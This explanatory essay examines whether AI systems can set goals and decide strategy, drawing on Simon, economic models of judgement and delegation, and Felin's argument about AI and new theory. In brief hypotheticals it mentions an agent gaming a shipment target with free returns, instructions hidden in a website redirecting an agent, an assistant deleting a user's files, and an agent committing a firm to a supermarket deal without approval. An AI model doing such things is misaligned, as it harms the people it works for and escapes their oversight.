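# Whether AI systems can set goals, and whether people must keep deciding strategy

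## What goals, priorities and strategy are, and what is being claimed

Goal setting means choosing what a person or an organisation will try to achieve, and strategy means choosing the main way to achieve it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has long helped with the work that follows both choices, such as forecasting and scheduling, and newer systems do more of it. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to produce text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. An AI agent is an LLM with tools and memory that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Economists, management scholars, philosophers and AI companies disagree about whether such systems can also choose the goals.

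A common answer is that AI can carry out the work, but people must still choose its goals, rank them and commit to a strategy. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a version of this answer in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a special issue of *Strategy Science*. They assign analysis to AI and leave people the authority to frame the problem and make the commitment. "Must" can mean that AI would choose badly, that human judgement will stay worth paying for, or that handing over the decision would be wrong. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

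### One firm, one product

A hypothetical nine-person firm roasts coffee and sells it to cafés in one region. Its owner is deciding whether to launch a canned cold coffee.

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. The owner's final goal is a firm that gives nine people a decent living and that she continues to own. A subgoal is a step taken to serve a goal already given, such as finding a canning plant by March. A firm's mission is its lasting statement of what it exists to do and for whom. Her firm's mission is to supply independent cafés with good coffee. A mission can differ from the owner's final goal, and this one leaves out who owns the firm, which she cares about a great deal.

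She has £50,000 to spend, and the old roasting machine needs an overhaul that would cost all of it. Choosing between the overhaul and the can is prioritising, which means ranking goals or tasks that compete for the same money, time or attention.

An organisation's strategy is the few choices that guide its other choices and are hard to reverse. Whether to sell the can in supermarkets is a strategic choice because it determines the price, the packaging and the size of the first run. It is also hard to reverse, because café owners who see the same can sold for less nearby will remember it. The colour of the can is not a strategic choice. Csaszar and colleagues compared earlier scholars' definitions of strategy and reached a similar one. They add that every strategy presupposes beliefs, often tacit, about which actions cause which results.

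Economists have built their formal models of AI and decisions on the remaining two terms, prediction and judgement. Prediction is an estimate of what will happen, or of what would happen if the firm took some action. Judgement, in the economic sense, is working out how much each possible outcome is worth. Suppose the can has a 40 per cent chance of success, that success would bring in £100,000, and that failure would lose the £50,000. The expected gain is 0.4 × £100,000 − 0.6 × £50,000 = £10,000, so the launch looks worthwhile. But the owner then realises that failure would force her to dismiss two roasters who have been with her from the start, and that she would give up £30,000 to avoid dismissing them. Failure now counts as a loss of £80,000. The expected gain becomes £40,000 − £48,000 = −£8,000, so she should not launch.

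The forecast is the same in both calculations. Better software might have made the 40 per cent estimate more accurate. It might even have predicted the £30,000 from her past decisions, but that prediction would be right only if it matched her own judgement.

### Facts and values in a decision

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations, made much the same distinction in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He held that a decision rests on factual premises and value premises. *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note by Simonsen (1994) that quotes the book closely, gives the example of a park foreman who can have his crew cut grass, plant, mend roads or clean up. The foreman's factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and his value premises are the standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation that law and society have set for the park.

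Factual and value premises differ in how they can be checked, not in how certain anyone is of them. A wild guess about next summer's sales of canned coffee is a factual premise, and the owner's unshakeable loyalty to her roasters is a value premise. Observation can correct the guess, whereas only fiat or consensus can validate a choice of ends, according to TheorizeIt's summary of Simon, *Administrative behavior, theory of*. In the same summary, the top of an organisation makes the "what" decisions and the bottom makes the "how" decisions. The common view of AI puts the machine at the bottom. The opening passage of Spender's *Simon and Knight* (2024) gives the underlying reason, which is that reasoning can start only once it has both values to achieve and facts about the world as inputs.

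Simon described ends and means as a chain, in which each level is an end for the levels below it and a means for those above. Finding a canning plant is an end for the employee who telephones the plants and a means for the owner. Simon acknowledged that this scheme does not separate facts from values cleanly. An employee sent to find "a good plant" has to decide how much a penny per can matters compared with how a plant treats its workers. This puts a value premise inside a decision about how to do the task. Whoever chooses the steps makes small value choices like this, and an AI agent given the same errand would too.

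Simon's remedy was to divide a decision into three tasks, which are listing the alternatives, working out the consequences of each, and comparing the sets of consequences. He also observed that only a few of the possible alternatives ever come to anyone's mind, so whoever writes the list shapes the result. A machine that did the first two tasks would therefore shape the decision even if people still made the comparison. A decision maker's frame is the set of options and outcomes they can represent and compare. If nobody thinks of licensing the recipe to a drinks company that already owns a canning line, the owner can't choose that option, however good their judgement is.

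### Where an AI system's goals come from

Like the foreman, an AI system mostly gets its value premises from outside. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write that for now the people who operate AI agents specify most of the agents' goals, while the agents can choose subgoals and plans. They see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this limit. Humans and other natural agents revise their end goals as well as their subgoals and plans.

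Suppose the owner asks an AI agent to find out whether the can is worth launching and, if it is, to prepare the launch. Her request is only one of the things that shape what the agent does. The earliest is the training objective. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), developers usually train a model first to predict the next word of a text, then adjust it further, in some cases by reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that it earns more of a reward the designers have specified. Unlike an instruction, a training objective is the measure used to change the model during training, and the finished model may pursue something else.

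The planning agent also receives instructions from its developer, the company that sells it. These accompany the owner's request, generally out of her sight, and may tell the agent to stick to business planning or to use a particular database of suppliers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes rules for ranking such instructions. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts the platform (OpenAI itself) first, the developer second and the user third, although developers and users may override many of the rules. The owner therefore ranks last, even though she commissioned the work. In the first edition of these rules, published in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) derived the assistant's objectives from the goals of different stakeholders. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* separates the company's goal from its models' goals more clearly. It says that the company aims to benefit humanity but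 does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. These documents are good evidence of what OpenAI intends but weak evidence of how its models behave.

The last goals are the subgoals that the agent works out for itself. It might ask three plants for quotations, look up the prices of rival drinks and draft a survey for the cafés without the owner mentioning any of these steps. She could hardly have listed them all, just as the passenger of a driverless taxi, in Chai and Railton's example, names a destination and not each turn. But a goal can go wrong at this stage even if nobody has changed it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the case of a user who asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and loses every file on it. It also warns of instructions that a third party has hidden in a website, which would give the agent an objective that neither the owner nor the developer chose.

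Hadfield and Koh argue that designers cannot write a reward that covers every case, a problem economists already know from employment contracts. They conclude that we can know that an AI agent is an optimiser and still be unsure what it optimises.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which is one way an incomplete goal fails. Suppose the owner tells the agent to maximise the number of cans shipped by the end of June. Until then, she has used shipments to judge how well the cafés like the drink. The agent offers every café free returns until September. Shipments triple, but they no longer reflect demand, and in September half the cans come back. A sales manager on a bonus might have done the same, so the law isn't an argument against AI in particular, but it does bear on how far firms can hand strategy over. Csaszar and colleagues expect companies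 to give AI discretion first where verifiability is high, meaning that someone can score a decision as good or bad quickly and reliably. Few strategic decisions can be scored that way, and an agent that works towards a poor score may raise it while harming the firm.

### Drafting a goal and having authority over it

An LLM can write ten mission statements for the coffee firm in about a minute, and some may be better than the current one. None is the firm's mission until the owner adopts it. The LLM lacks authority, which Simon, as quoted by Simonsen, defined as the power to make decisions which guide the actions of another. The subordinate accepts the superior's decision as a premise without first deliberating on whether it is expedient. An agent that splits "prepare the launch" into forty subgoals accepts that goal from the owner in the same way, and she can withdraw it.

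Authority over a goal includes the right to change it. If the agent concludes that the can will make money only in supermarkets, it has made a factual claim. Whether a supplier of independent cafés should become a supplier of supermarkets is a question about the mission, and an agent that signed with a supermarket without approval would be making that decision itself.

Simon's definition has the awkward consequence that an owner can become her own agent's subordinate. If she stops reading the agent's proposals and approves them all, she takes its output as a premise without deliberation, which is how Simon described a subordinate. She has not formally delegated the decision, in the sense of giving an AI system the right to decide and not only to advise. There is also still a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the decision or can stop it, but in practice the agent sets the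 goals. Who holds authority in a firm therefore depends on how often people review proposals and sometimes refuse them, as well as on who has the right to do so.

### Capability, economics and authority

Simon returned to the subject in a 1960 essay that asked whether machines would manage the corporation. In 1957, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount, he had announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The 1960 essay predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years", that is, before 1985, machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Langlois (2002) quotes the essay at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. He was still unsure whether computers had duplicated human problem solving, and he judged them far from human perception and movement.

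But Simon distinguished what machines could do from what firms would use them for. He imagined computers that were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and that matched the executives' quality in both. An hour of computer time would then save a hundred executive hours on investments but only ten on grievances. While computer time is scarce, the firm should use it for investments and leave the grievances to executives. This is the principle of comparative advantage. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a paper from the research institute RAND, similarly held that the choice between person and computer would come to depend less on feasibility than on economic and other consequences. Simon's example conflicts with the common view of AI, since the machine decides where the money goes. His conclusion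 also depends on computer time being scarce. If computer time costs almost nothing, a tenfold speed advantage is reason enough to give computers the grievances too.

Others of the period hoped that people and machines would work as partners. Yet even Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) granted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only the brain could do. Anyone who argues that people are valuable because of what machines cannot do has to account for that possibility.

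The capability claim is that AI sets goals badly. Researchers can test this for subgoals and strategies by giving managers and AI systems the same situation and comparing how their choices turn out. Worse results from the AI systems would support the claim, especially if newer models with full access to the firm's records still did worse. The claim would be weaker if the systems matched experienced managers on later results. Ratings of how sensible a plan sounds should count for less, because a plan can read well and fail. Researchers can't test final goals this way, because scoring an outcome requires a goal to score it by. For example, low profits would not show that an owner was wrong to prefer a small firm to a rich one. Researchers can still test whether a system correctly understands what a person wants and whether it ranks competing aims consistently over time.

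The economic claim is that human judgement stays scarce and valuable. Evidence for it would include rising pay for people who choose well as prediction gets cheaper, and trials in which a person and an AI system together beat the system alone. It would count against the claim if firms that left their choices to AI outgrew their rivals. Langlois expects people to move into work that calls for judgement amid ambiguity and surprise. His reasons are mainly economic and don't depend on AI having reached a limit in what it can do, so the claim could hold even if AI were the better judge. Firms may also accept slightly worse choices from AI because they cost almost nothing, in which case the claim could fail even though people were still better judges.

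The authority claim is that people ought to hold the final decision even if AI would make it better. Csaszar and colleagues discuss what AI can, could and should do. They qualify their statements about ability with phrases such as "at least for now", but they put no such limit on the "should", writing that accountability and ethical discernment remain indispensable even as the potential of AI grows. No test score can refute the authority claim, but facts can strengthen or weaken it. It is stronger where the people who live with a decision can question whoever made it and get it reversed, and weaker where the human approver has stopped reading, or where human choices do serious harm to others that an AI system would have avoided. The coffee firm is an easy case because the owner is free to run her own business badly. A hospital board does not have that freedom. If good evidence showed that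 an AI system would rank the hospital's priorities so that fewer patients died, the board would owe those patients a reason for keeping the decision.

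## Economic models of judgement and delegation

The best-known formal statement of the economic claim is *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), by the University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb. The paper treats recent AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, and examines how this affects the value of the other things a decision needs. In its model, judgement means working out what each outcome is worth, which takes time, whereas textbook decision theory assumes that the decision maker already knows.

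### A forecast and a valuation

The coffee firm's choice depended on how much it would lose if it failed, and the same is true more generally. Suppose a large drinks company can launch a product that gains £4 million if it succeeds and loses £L million if it fails. If p is the probability of success, the expected gain in millions of pounds is 4p − L(1 − p), so the company should launch when p > L/(4 + L). Its forecasting system estimates p at 0.35, and no better estimate is possible. If failure would waste £1 million of stock, the launch is worth £0.75 million. If failure would also close a factory that the directors would give up £3 million to keep open, L rises to 4 and the launch is worth −£1.2 million. Even with the best possible estimate of p, the directors cannot decide whether to launch until they have valued the failure.

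The forecast determines how exact the valuation must be. At p = 0.35, the company should launch only if L is below £2.15 million. At p = 0.95, it should launch unless L is above £76 million, so a rough estimate of L is enough. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with card fraud. A bank has to weigh the cost of refusing an honest customer against the cost of paying a thief only when it is unsure whether a payment is legitimate. Better prediction can therefore make judgement matter less in a particular decision.

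Judgement has a larger role in their formal model, where a person can know exactly what will happen and still not know which action is better. The world will be in one of two states. A safe action has the same payoff in both. In each state, a risky action has either a higher or a lower payoff than the safe one, and the decision maker doesn't know which until she has thought about that state. Suppose the safe action's payoff is 6, the risky action's payoff is equally likely to be 10 or 0 in each state, and the first state has a 55 per cent chance of occurring.

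With neither prediction nor judgement, she expects 5 from the risky action, so she takes the safe 6. Perfect prediction of the state changes nothing on its own, because she still expects 5 from the risky action in whichever state she predicts. Free judgement without prediction raises her average payoff to 7, because a quarter of the time she learns that the risky action pays 10 in both states and takes it. With both, she averages 8, because she takes the risky action whenever it pays 10 in the coming state and the safe 6 otherwise. Prediction therefore raises her average payoff only when she also has judgement, in which case it adds 1.

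In the model, judgement takes time, which delays the payoff and reduces its value. If working out one state preserves 80 per cent of that value, perfect prediction is worth 0.4 in this example. At 97 per cent, it is worth about 1.1, because prediction spares the decision-maker from thinking about a state that won't occur. If she can judge instantly, its value falls to 1.0, because she would have thought through both states anyway. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other, when judgement is slow but still worth the wait. They become substitutes once judgement is quick enough. The popular claim that cheaper prediction always makes judgement more valuable is stronger than what they proved.

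They also consider a world with many possible states, only some of which an AI system can identify. Judgement is worth more when the system can identify more states. If the world grows more complicated and the system can't identify the added states, judgement loses value because people fall back on a safe default. Much of strategy may be decided under these conditions.

Agrawal and colleagues assumed, in a footnote, that only humans can do judgement, so none of this shows that judgement will remain human work. They made the assumption because AI could not work out people's preferences outside simple experiments in closed settings.

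### Writing the payoffs down, or inferring them

Even if the payoffs reside in people, people can't write them all down once and hand over the list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains why, using the comparison with contracts that Hadfield and Koh also draw. Contracts have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, because thinking through and drafting every clause costs more than it saves, and because a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker would walk round it, even if the contract didn't mention it.

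The directors of the drinks company would soon meet the same difficulty. They have put a value on a failure that closes a factory, but not on one that also makes a child ill, or one that embarrasses a rival they hope to buy. If ten yes-or-no features of an outcome matter to them, there are 1,024 combinations, and the value of one feature often depends on the others.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work despite being incomplete because law and custom supply the missing terms. They conclude that AI systems need some way of drawing on the same background. This is weaker support for having people keep deciding strategy than it may seem, because employers also delegate to human employees without being able to write out their objectives in full. An incomplete objective shows that whoever does the work must fill gaps, but not whether people or AI systems would fill them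 better.

An AI system might also learn payoffs by watching what people choose. Suppose the directors once refused a launch with the same stakes at p = 0.30 and approved one at p = 0.40. The refusal implies that L is above £1.7 million, and the approval implies that it is below £2.7 million. This range doesn't settle the launch at 0.35, where the dividing line is £2.15 million. The inference also depends on the directors having believed the forecasts, because a choice reflects both beliefs and values, and one choice can't separate them. If they privately thought the chance was 0.20 when the system forecast 0.30, their refusal implies only that L is above £1 million.

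This matters less when there are enough choices. A bank that handles millions of card payments has a long record of which mistakes it minds most. A company that launches a major product every three years has almost no such record, and its directors may have changed since the last launch. But a system could ask the directors about hypothetical launches, and each honest and consistent answer could halve the remaining range. Five such answers would shrink a range of £1 million to about £30,000.

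In the 2019 model this can't happen, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that knowledge of a payoff expires as soon as the decision is made. They treat judgement that accumulates as experience in a separate paper. If judgement does accumulate, a machine can store it, and one afternoon of a director's judgement can be used for years. The directors would still be the source of L, but the economic claim requires them to have a scarce skill that others must keep buying.

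### Which skills the tools replace

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates two kinds of judgement and contrasts both with implementation skill, the ability to carry out the work. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving. Payoff judgement is the ability to tell which action suits a situation that someone has already identified, and it corresponds to judgement in the same economists' 2019 model.

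The paper's simplest case is a designer who improves a product round by round and stops when she can't see anything else to improve. If she finds an improvement with probability γ each round, and each is worth M net of her effort, the process is worth γM/(1 − γ). This is M when γ = 0.5 and 4M when γ = 0.8. A design program that raises M from 1 to 1.5 is therefore worth 0.5 to the less observant designer and 2 to the more observant one. For this reason, the paper concludes that such tools always complement opportunity judgement, the ability to spot improvements.

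"Always" holds only if γ depends on the person and not on the tool. Agrawal and colleagues say in another footnote that they keep γ the same with and without the tool. If an AI system instead proposes improvements and brings both designers up to γ = 0.8, each produces 6 and the observant designer's advantage disappears. The assumption that tools don't help people find opportunities has replaced the 2019 assumption that only people can value outcomes, and it is at least as doubtful for an LLM that can list fifty product ideas on request.

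Better payoff judgement has a more mixed effect on the value of an AI tool. A physician who knows the right treatment for each disease gains more from a diagnostic AI than one who doesn't, because a correct diagnosis helps only if someone can act on it. But people with a better tool put in less effort, and in the general model this fall in effort can cancel the tool's contribution to success. In the version that Agrawal and colleagues use to study wages, the two cancel exactly, so better payoff judgement adds nothing to the tool's value.

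That version also predicts how the tool affects pay. The tool's boost is inversely proportional to implementation skill, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost. When workers differ enough in that skill, pay gaps narrow at first. As the tool improves, they widen again because people who spot more opportunities use it more often. Agrawal and colleagues found little evidence that distinguishes between the skills. Their best example is an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024), who gave an AI tool to some participants in a university debating competition. The tool made weaker debaters clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation, and credibility and refutation as judgement. That is plausible, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

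### An AI strategist that has to persuade

A firm can have an excellent forecast and a careful valuation and still fail because its managers make conflicting decisions. Eric van den Steen's formal theory treats strategy as the few choices that guide the others. Under this theory, a decision is strategic if it is uncertain beforehand, if people can rely on it once it is announced, and if many other decisions should fit with it. In *AI as Strategist*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Gans (2025) adds an AI system to the theory and asks when it would do the strategist's job better than a person.

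Each manager in the model makes one decision. The decision earns money if it suits the market, and more if it fits the other managers' decisions. These two goals sometimes conflict, as when the best packaging for a drink is wrong for the shops that the sales manager has chosen. The strategist investigates one decision and forms a view with some degree of confidence. A strategist with control imposes that view, while one with only influence announces it, and the manager follows it with a probability that Gans calls agreement.

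Suppose the strategist would be right 90 per cent of the time and the manager, without the strategist, 60 per cent. If the strategist controls the decision, it is right 90 per cent of the time. If the strategist only has influence and the manager agrees 80 per cent of the time, the decision is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84 per cent of the time, so control adds six percentage points. If the manager agrees only 40 per cent of the time, the decision is right 72 per cent of the time and control adds eighteen points. Formal authority therefore helps most when the manager is least likely to believe the strategist.

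Gans then supposes that managers trust AI where data are plentiful, because it can show its working and its record, so it needs little authority there. In his example, managers follow an AI strategist on a manufacturer's supply chain 85 per cent of the time and a human one 70 per cent. On entry into a new market, they follow the AI 40 per cent of the time and the human 80 per cent. The AI strategist could therefore manage the supply chain by advice, but would need formal authority over the new market, where its analysis is weaker. Gans expects control to be most valuable to an AI strategist when it has a moderate amount of data, because with very little it has nothing useful to impose, and with a great deal people follow it voluntarily.

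Gans's supply-chain result is less robust than his text suggests. In his formula, authority improves both coordination and the decision itself. Coordination favours giving authority to the human strategist, whom managers follow less, but decision quality slightly favours giving it to the AI (0.22 against 0.19). On his numbers, the human needs authority more than the AI does only if better coordination is worth over a fifth of what the right decision is worth. These figures don't follow from the simple sum above because his formula values an accepted recommendation at the manager's confidence, not the strategist's. In the market-entry example, Gans mistakenly prints 0.16 for the human strategist. His inputs give 0.32, which is still below the AI's 0.46.

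The larger weakness is the premise. Gans acknowledges that he assumes AI has an edge in data-rich areas, and that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people extrapolates from stereotypes. The premise doesn't fit an LLM that writes persuasively about an unfamiliar market on thin evidence. Such a system might persuade a manager even where its analysis is poor, which would make the manager's decisions worse. If the system is right 50 per cent of the time and the manager alone would be right 70 per cent of the time, a manager who follows it on 80 per cent of occasions is right only 54 per cent of the time. The coffee firm's owner who approves every proposal unread agrees 100 per cent of the time, so her agent no longer needs control to get its proposals adopted.

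Gans recommends that people keep formal control in the data-rich areas too, for accountability. This is the authority claim, and it needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from his equations, which include only revenue and the cost of investigation.

### When every firm delegates its strategy

Competition may push firms to delegate more than any of them would choose to alone. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) assumes, without modelling how it came about, that every firm in a market has handed its choice of business model to its own AI agent. Neshenko and Ryall give each agent the goal of maximising its firm's market value, so their model bears on strategy but not on whether AI systems can set final goals.

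Each agent works within an "awareness frame", which contains a catalogue of business models it could propose, a catalogue of results it can record, and a set of forecasting rules, each with a probability of being true. The catalogues are finite but can run to trillions of entries, including combinations that no firm has ever tried. Every period, the agent forecasts the profit from each business model over a fixed number of periods ahead and picks the best. It then observes the result of that model, but not what the others would have produced, and updates its probabilities.

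Suppose the current business model earns 10 a year and another in the catalogue would earn 15, but the agent forecasts only 8 for it. The agent keeps the current model, which earns the 10 it expected, so it never learns that the forecast of 8 is wrong. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's choice is the best one given its forecasts, and its forecasts are right about everything that happens. Neshenko and Ryall prove that their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in finite time. The firm may still bring out new drinks every summer, but it has stopped adding to the set of business models it uses, which is what they mean by strategic lock-in.

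In a worked example, two firms choose how much to produce. If both produce 22.5 units, the price is 55 and each earns about 1,013. Either could earn 1,125 by producing 30 units while the other stayed at 22.5. But the agents initially expect to earn 837 from producing 22.5 units and 778 from producing 30, so both choose 22.5, see high prices and become more confident in that choice. The result resembles a cartel, although the agents never communicate or threaten each other. If each had produced 30 units, as in ordinary competition between two such firms, the price would have been 40. Lock-in therefore raises the firms' profits here, and customers pay more.

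A forecast of 8 for a new business model might average a 30 per cent chance of 15 and a 70 per cent chance of 5. If the old model earns 10, a firm that tries the new one for a year would lose an expected 2. Since it could return to the old model if the trial failed, it would gain an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in each later year. An agent that plans over two years would refuse the trial, but one that plans over three would accept it. An agent therefore stays locked into a bad strategy only if it has a short horizon or is unduly pessimistic about untried options. Neshenko and Ryall accept that experiments stop only when stopping is best given the agent's initial beliefs. Their theorem shows that forecasts about the chosen path become accurate, but it sets no limit on how long this takes. Whether a better option remains untried depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The theorem also requires the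 market's underlying rules to stay fixed. A change in tastes could make the forecasts inaccurate and lead an agent to search again.

In the model, people are the ones who can add to the catalogue. For example, a retailer's agent that already knows a cheap format and a high-quality format can combine them into a good-value format without help. If the marketing managers discover that different customers mean different things by quality, and add that distinction to the system, the agent can consider formats it could not represent before. One such addition can restart learning throughout the market, and the new equilibrium may be better or worse for the firm that made the addition.

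Neshenko and Ryall assume, rather than derive, that people can sense that their picture of the world is incomplete and look for what is missing, and that present AI cannot. In support they list weaknesses of AI, including poor causal reasoning, which is also central to Felin's argument that AI cannot do strategy. Some of the list is out of date. They cite a 2023 study in which AI systems did far worse than people on the abstract puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on this original series, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (2026). The score removes one support for the assumption but doesn't refute it, because solving a puzzle that somebody else has posed is different from noticing that a business has overlooked something.

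The mathematical result holds without the stipulation. Neshenko and Ryall concede in a footnote that a person can know of something the agent doesn't without having powers beyond AI's. A second AI system with a different catalogue could play the same part if the firm let it edit the first system's catalogue. Human firms can also have the agent's problem, since a board that learns only from the strategies it has tried learns no more about the others than an AI agent does. The paper cites earlier research on companies whose managers kept underinvesting in better processes because their own experience never showed them the benefit. The model gives a firm good reason to bring in outside ideas, but no reason to think that its present managers will supply them.

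Nor will managers necessarily want to. A manager in the model searches for a new business model only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds and s is the yearly saving it would bring. With probability ω, the market settles back into its comfortable state and the firm keeps the saving. Otherwise competition erases the saving and costs the firm the same amount again. The disruption lasts d years, and δ is what £1 next year is worth today. The right-hand side contains the cost of searching (K), the cost of retaliation and a rough transition (φ), and the value of carrying on as before (V), which the firm forgoes while the market relearns.

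Suppose the search has an even chance of saving £4 million a year, ω is 0.8, the disruption lasts two years, δ is 0.9, and K and φ together come to £2 million. The left side is then £9.7 million. If carrying on is worth £50 million, the right side is £6.75 million and the manager searches. If it is worth £100 million, the right side is £11.5 million and she does not. The better the AI agent has done, the less reason she has to interfere. This depends on the strong assumption that the firm loses all its ordinary profit during the disruption. If it kept half, the manager would search in the second case too. Where the result holds, it counts against the economic claim, since a human ability can be real and useful to customers but still earn little because the firm's owners prefer not to use it.

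### Whether human work remains a bottleneck

Economists have a more general reason to expect human work to keep its value. Suppose a strategic decision takes ten hours of analysis and two hours of valuation by a director. If AI cuts the analysis time to zero, the firm decides six times as fast, but it can't go any faster however good the AI becomes, because the director still needs two hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this reasoning to whole economies. Growth can depend on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, and if people do those tasks, their share of income can hold up even when machines do nearly everything else.

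The argument needs some essential task that stays with people. Economists have often assumed one, as Agrawal and colleagues noted in 2019. They cited Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), who called it natural to assume that only labour can perform newly created tasks, and Benzell and colleagues (2015), whose model assumes that machines can't replace empathetic workers. If AI learned the director's valuations well enough to handle nine decisions in ten, the average wait would fall from two hours to twelve minutes. The cases left to her would still be a bottleneck, but the total number of decisions would have to rise tenfold to fill the same working week.

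Pascual Restrepo, who co-wrote that 2017 paper, models an economy without a protected human task in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that enough computing power can perform all economically valuable work. He divides this work into bottlenecks, which are essential to growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck. People may keep some supplementary work, but nobody pays them more than the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. If replacing an hour of a director's judgement takes computing power worth £20, she can earn at most £20 for that hour. Wages need not collapse, but labour's share of income tends towards zero because output keeps growing with computing power and wages don't.

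Simon's comparative advantage still applies in Restrepo's model, so people still have work to do. But it no longer guarantees that they earn much of what the economy produces, because Simon's argument relied on a shortage of computer time that Restrepo removes. Restrepo's conclusion is also conditional, because he assumes the capability without arguing that it will arrive, just as the bottleneck models assume that it won't. Together, the models show that the value of human judgement depends on whether machines can do it and at what cost, but neither group provides evidence on that point.

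Some human judgement could stay scarce even in Restrepo's economy, if customers, courts or employees insisted that a person make the decision. An AI system could make the same choice as the director, but that would not satisfy them. The firm would then be paying the director because they accept her as the person who decides, and it would keep paying her for as long as they cared who decided.

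## The case that AI cannot do strategy, and the replies

Neshenko and Ryall assumed that people can contribute strategic ideas that AI cannot. Teppo Felin, a strategy scholar at the University of Utah, argues that this must be true. He and Matthias Holweg made the argument in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), and he restated it at a conference in Utah in August 2025. The speakers turned their remarks into short essays, which Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) published as *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate*. The collection appears in the special issue that *Can AI Do Strategy?* introduces.

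Felin thinks the obstacle lies in how AI systems work, so he doesn't expect it to disappear as they grow. They learn from records of the past, generalise over populations, and recombine what they have learnt according to which things have gone together before. In his view, a good strategy depends on a new theory of cause and effect that one actor holds and most others disagree with. This claim is about the ability to form a strategy, and it has little bearing on final goals. The coffee firm's owner, for example, doesn't need a new theory to want a decent living for nine people.

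### Learning from the past

Felin and Holweg ask the reader to imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on all the scientific text written by then. That year the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. If asked about his theory, the LLM would call it delusional and wrong, because it would mirror the orthodox views in its training text. Felin concludes that an LLM can restate accepted views fluently but has no way to develop a new theory or judge one.

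The Galileo example is less clear than it looks. Copernicus had published his theory in 1543, so the training text would have included his book as well as Kepler's and Galileo's. An LLM learns to continue many kinds of text, including minority views, and could probably have set out the Copernican case on request. Knowing which side to believe would have been harder, but it was hard for people too. In Tycho Brahe's rival system, the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a motionless Earth, and this also explained the phases of Venus that Galileo had seen. Galileo's own proof that the Earth moves, based on the tides, was wrong. Most educated people of 1633 would have failed Felin and Holweg's test, so it compares AI with one of the few who turned out to be right.

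Galileo also had observations that no older text contained. An LLM that can only read would lack such observations, but an AI agent that can commission a survey or run a trial can collect new data.

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan who thinks AI can do strategy, replies that people also learn only from past experience. People still have new ideas, so learning from the past doesn't by itself prevent them. Csaszar suggests that AI systems could find new ideas by searching very large numbers of options, by having several agents criticise one another's plans, or by combining LLMs with other kinds of model. His reply refutes the simplest version of Felin's premise, but it doesn't show that any of these methods works for strategy. Felin could answer that people develop new ideas from old experience by forming theories, which they use to decide what to try next.

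Time-locked models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, could turn the 1633 example into a real experiment. Göttlich and colleagues (2025), at the University of Zurich, trained a family of them called Ranke-4B on books and newspapers, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. A current LLM asked to judge an invention's prospects in 1913 can draw on later text about what happened to it, but the earliest Ranke model cannot. Felin calls these models an empirical test of the thought experiment and says that they cannot reason usefully about the future. But he does not report anyone testing Ranke-4B.

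A proper test might give the 1913 model several hundred pairs of inventions or business ideas from the next decade and ask which of each pair would succeed. The experimenters could then compare its choices with forecasts published at the time. They would also have to check how well the model answers questions about its own period, because Ranke-4B might fail just because it is small. It has about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is few by current standards.

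Mathematics gives some evidence against the claim that LLMs produce nothing new. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the result is new or interesting, and mathematicians have had little time to judge that. If even a few of the checked results are new, Felin's statement that an LLM has no way of going beyond its training text is too strong.

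That would still leave most of his argument about strategy standing. A proof follows from axioms, and a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. A theory about why cafés will stock canned coffee has to be true of the world, and nobody can check it before the cafés have decided. Proving a statement is also different from choosing which statement is worth proving. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing problems that he could not solve, and an AI system that solved one would be answering a question that Erdős had chosen.

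### Averages, unusual firms and disagreement

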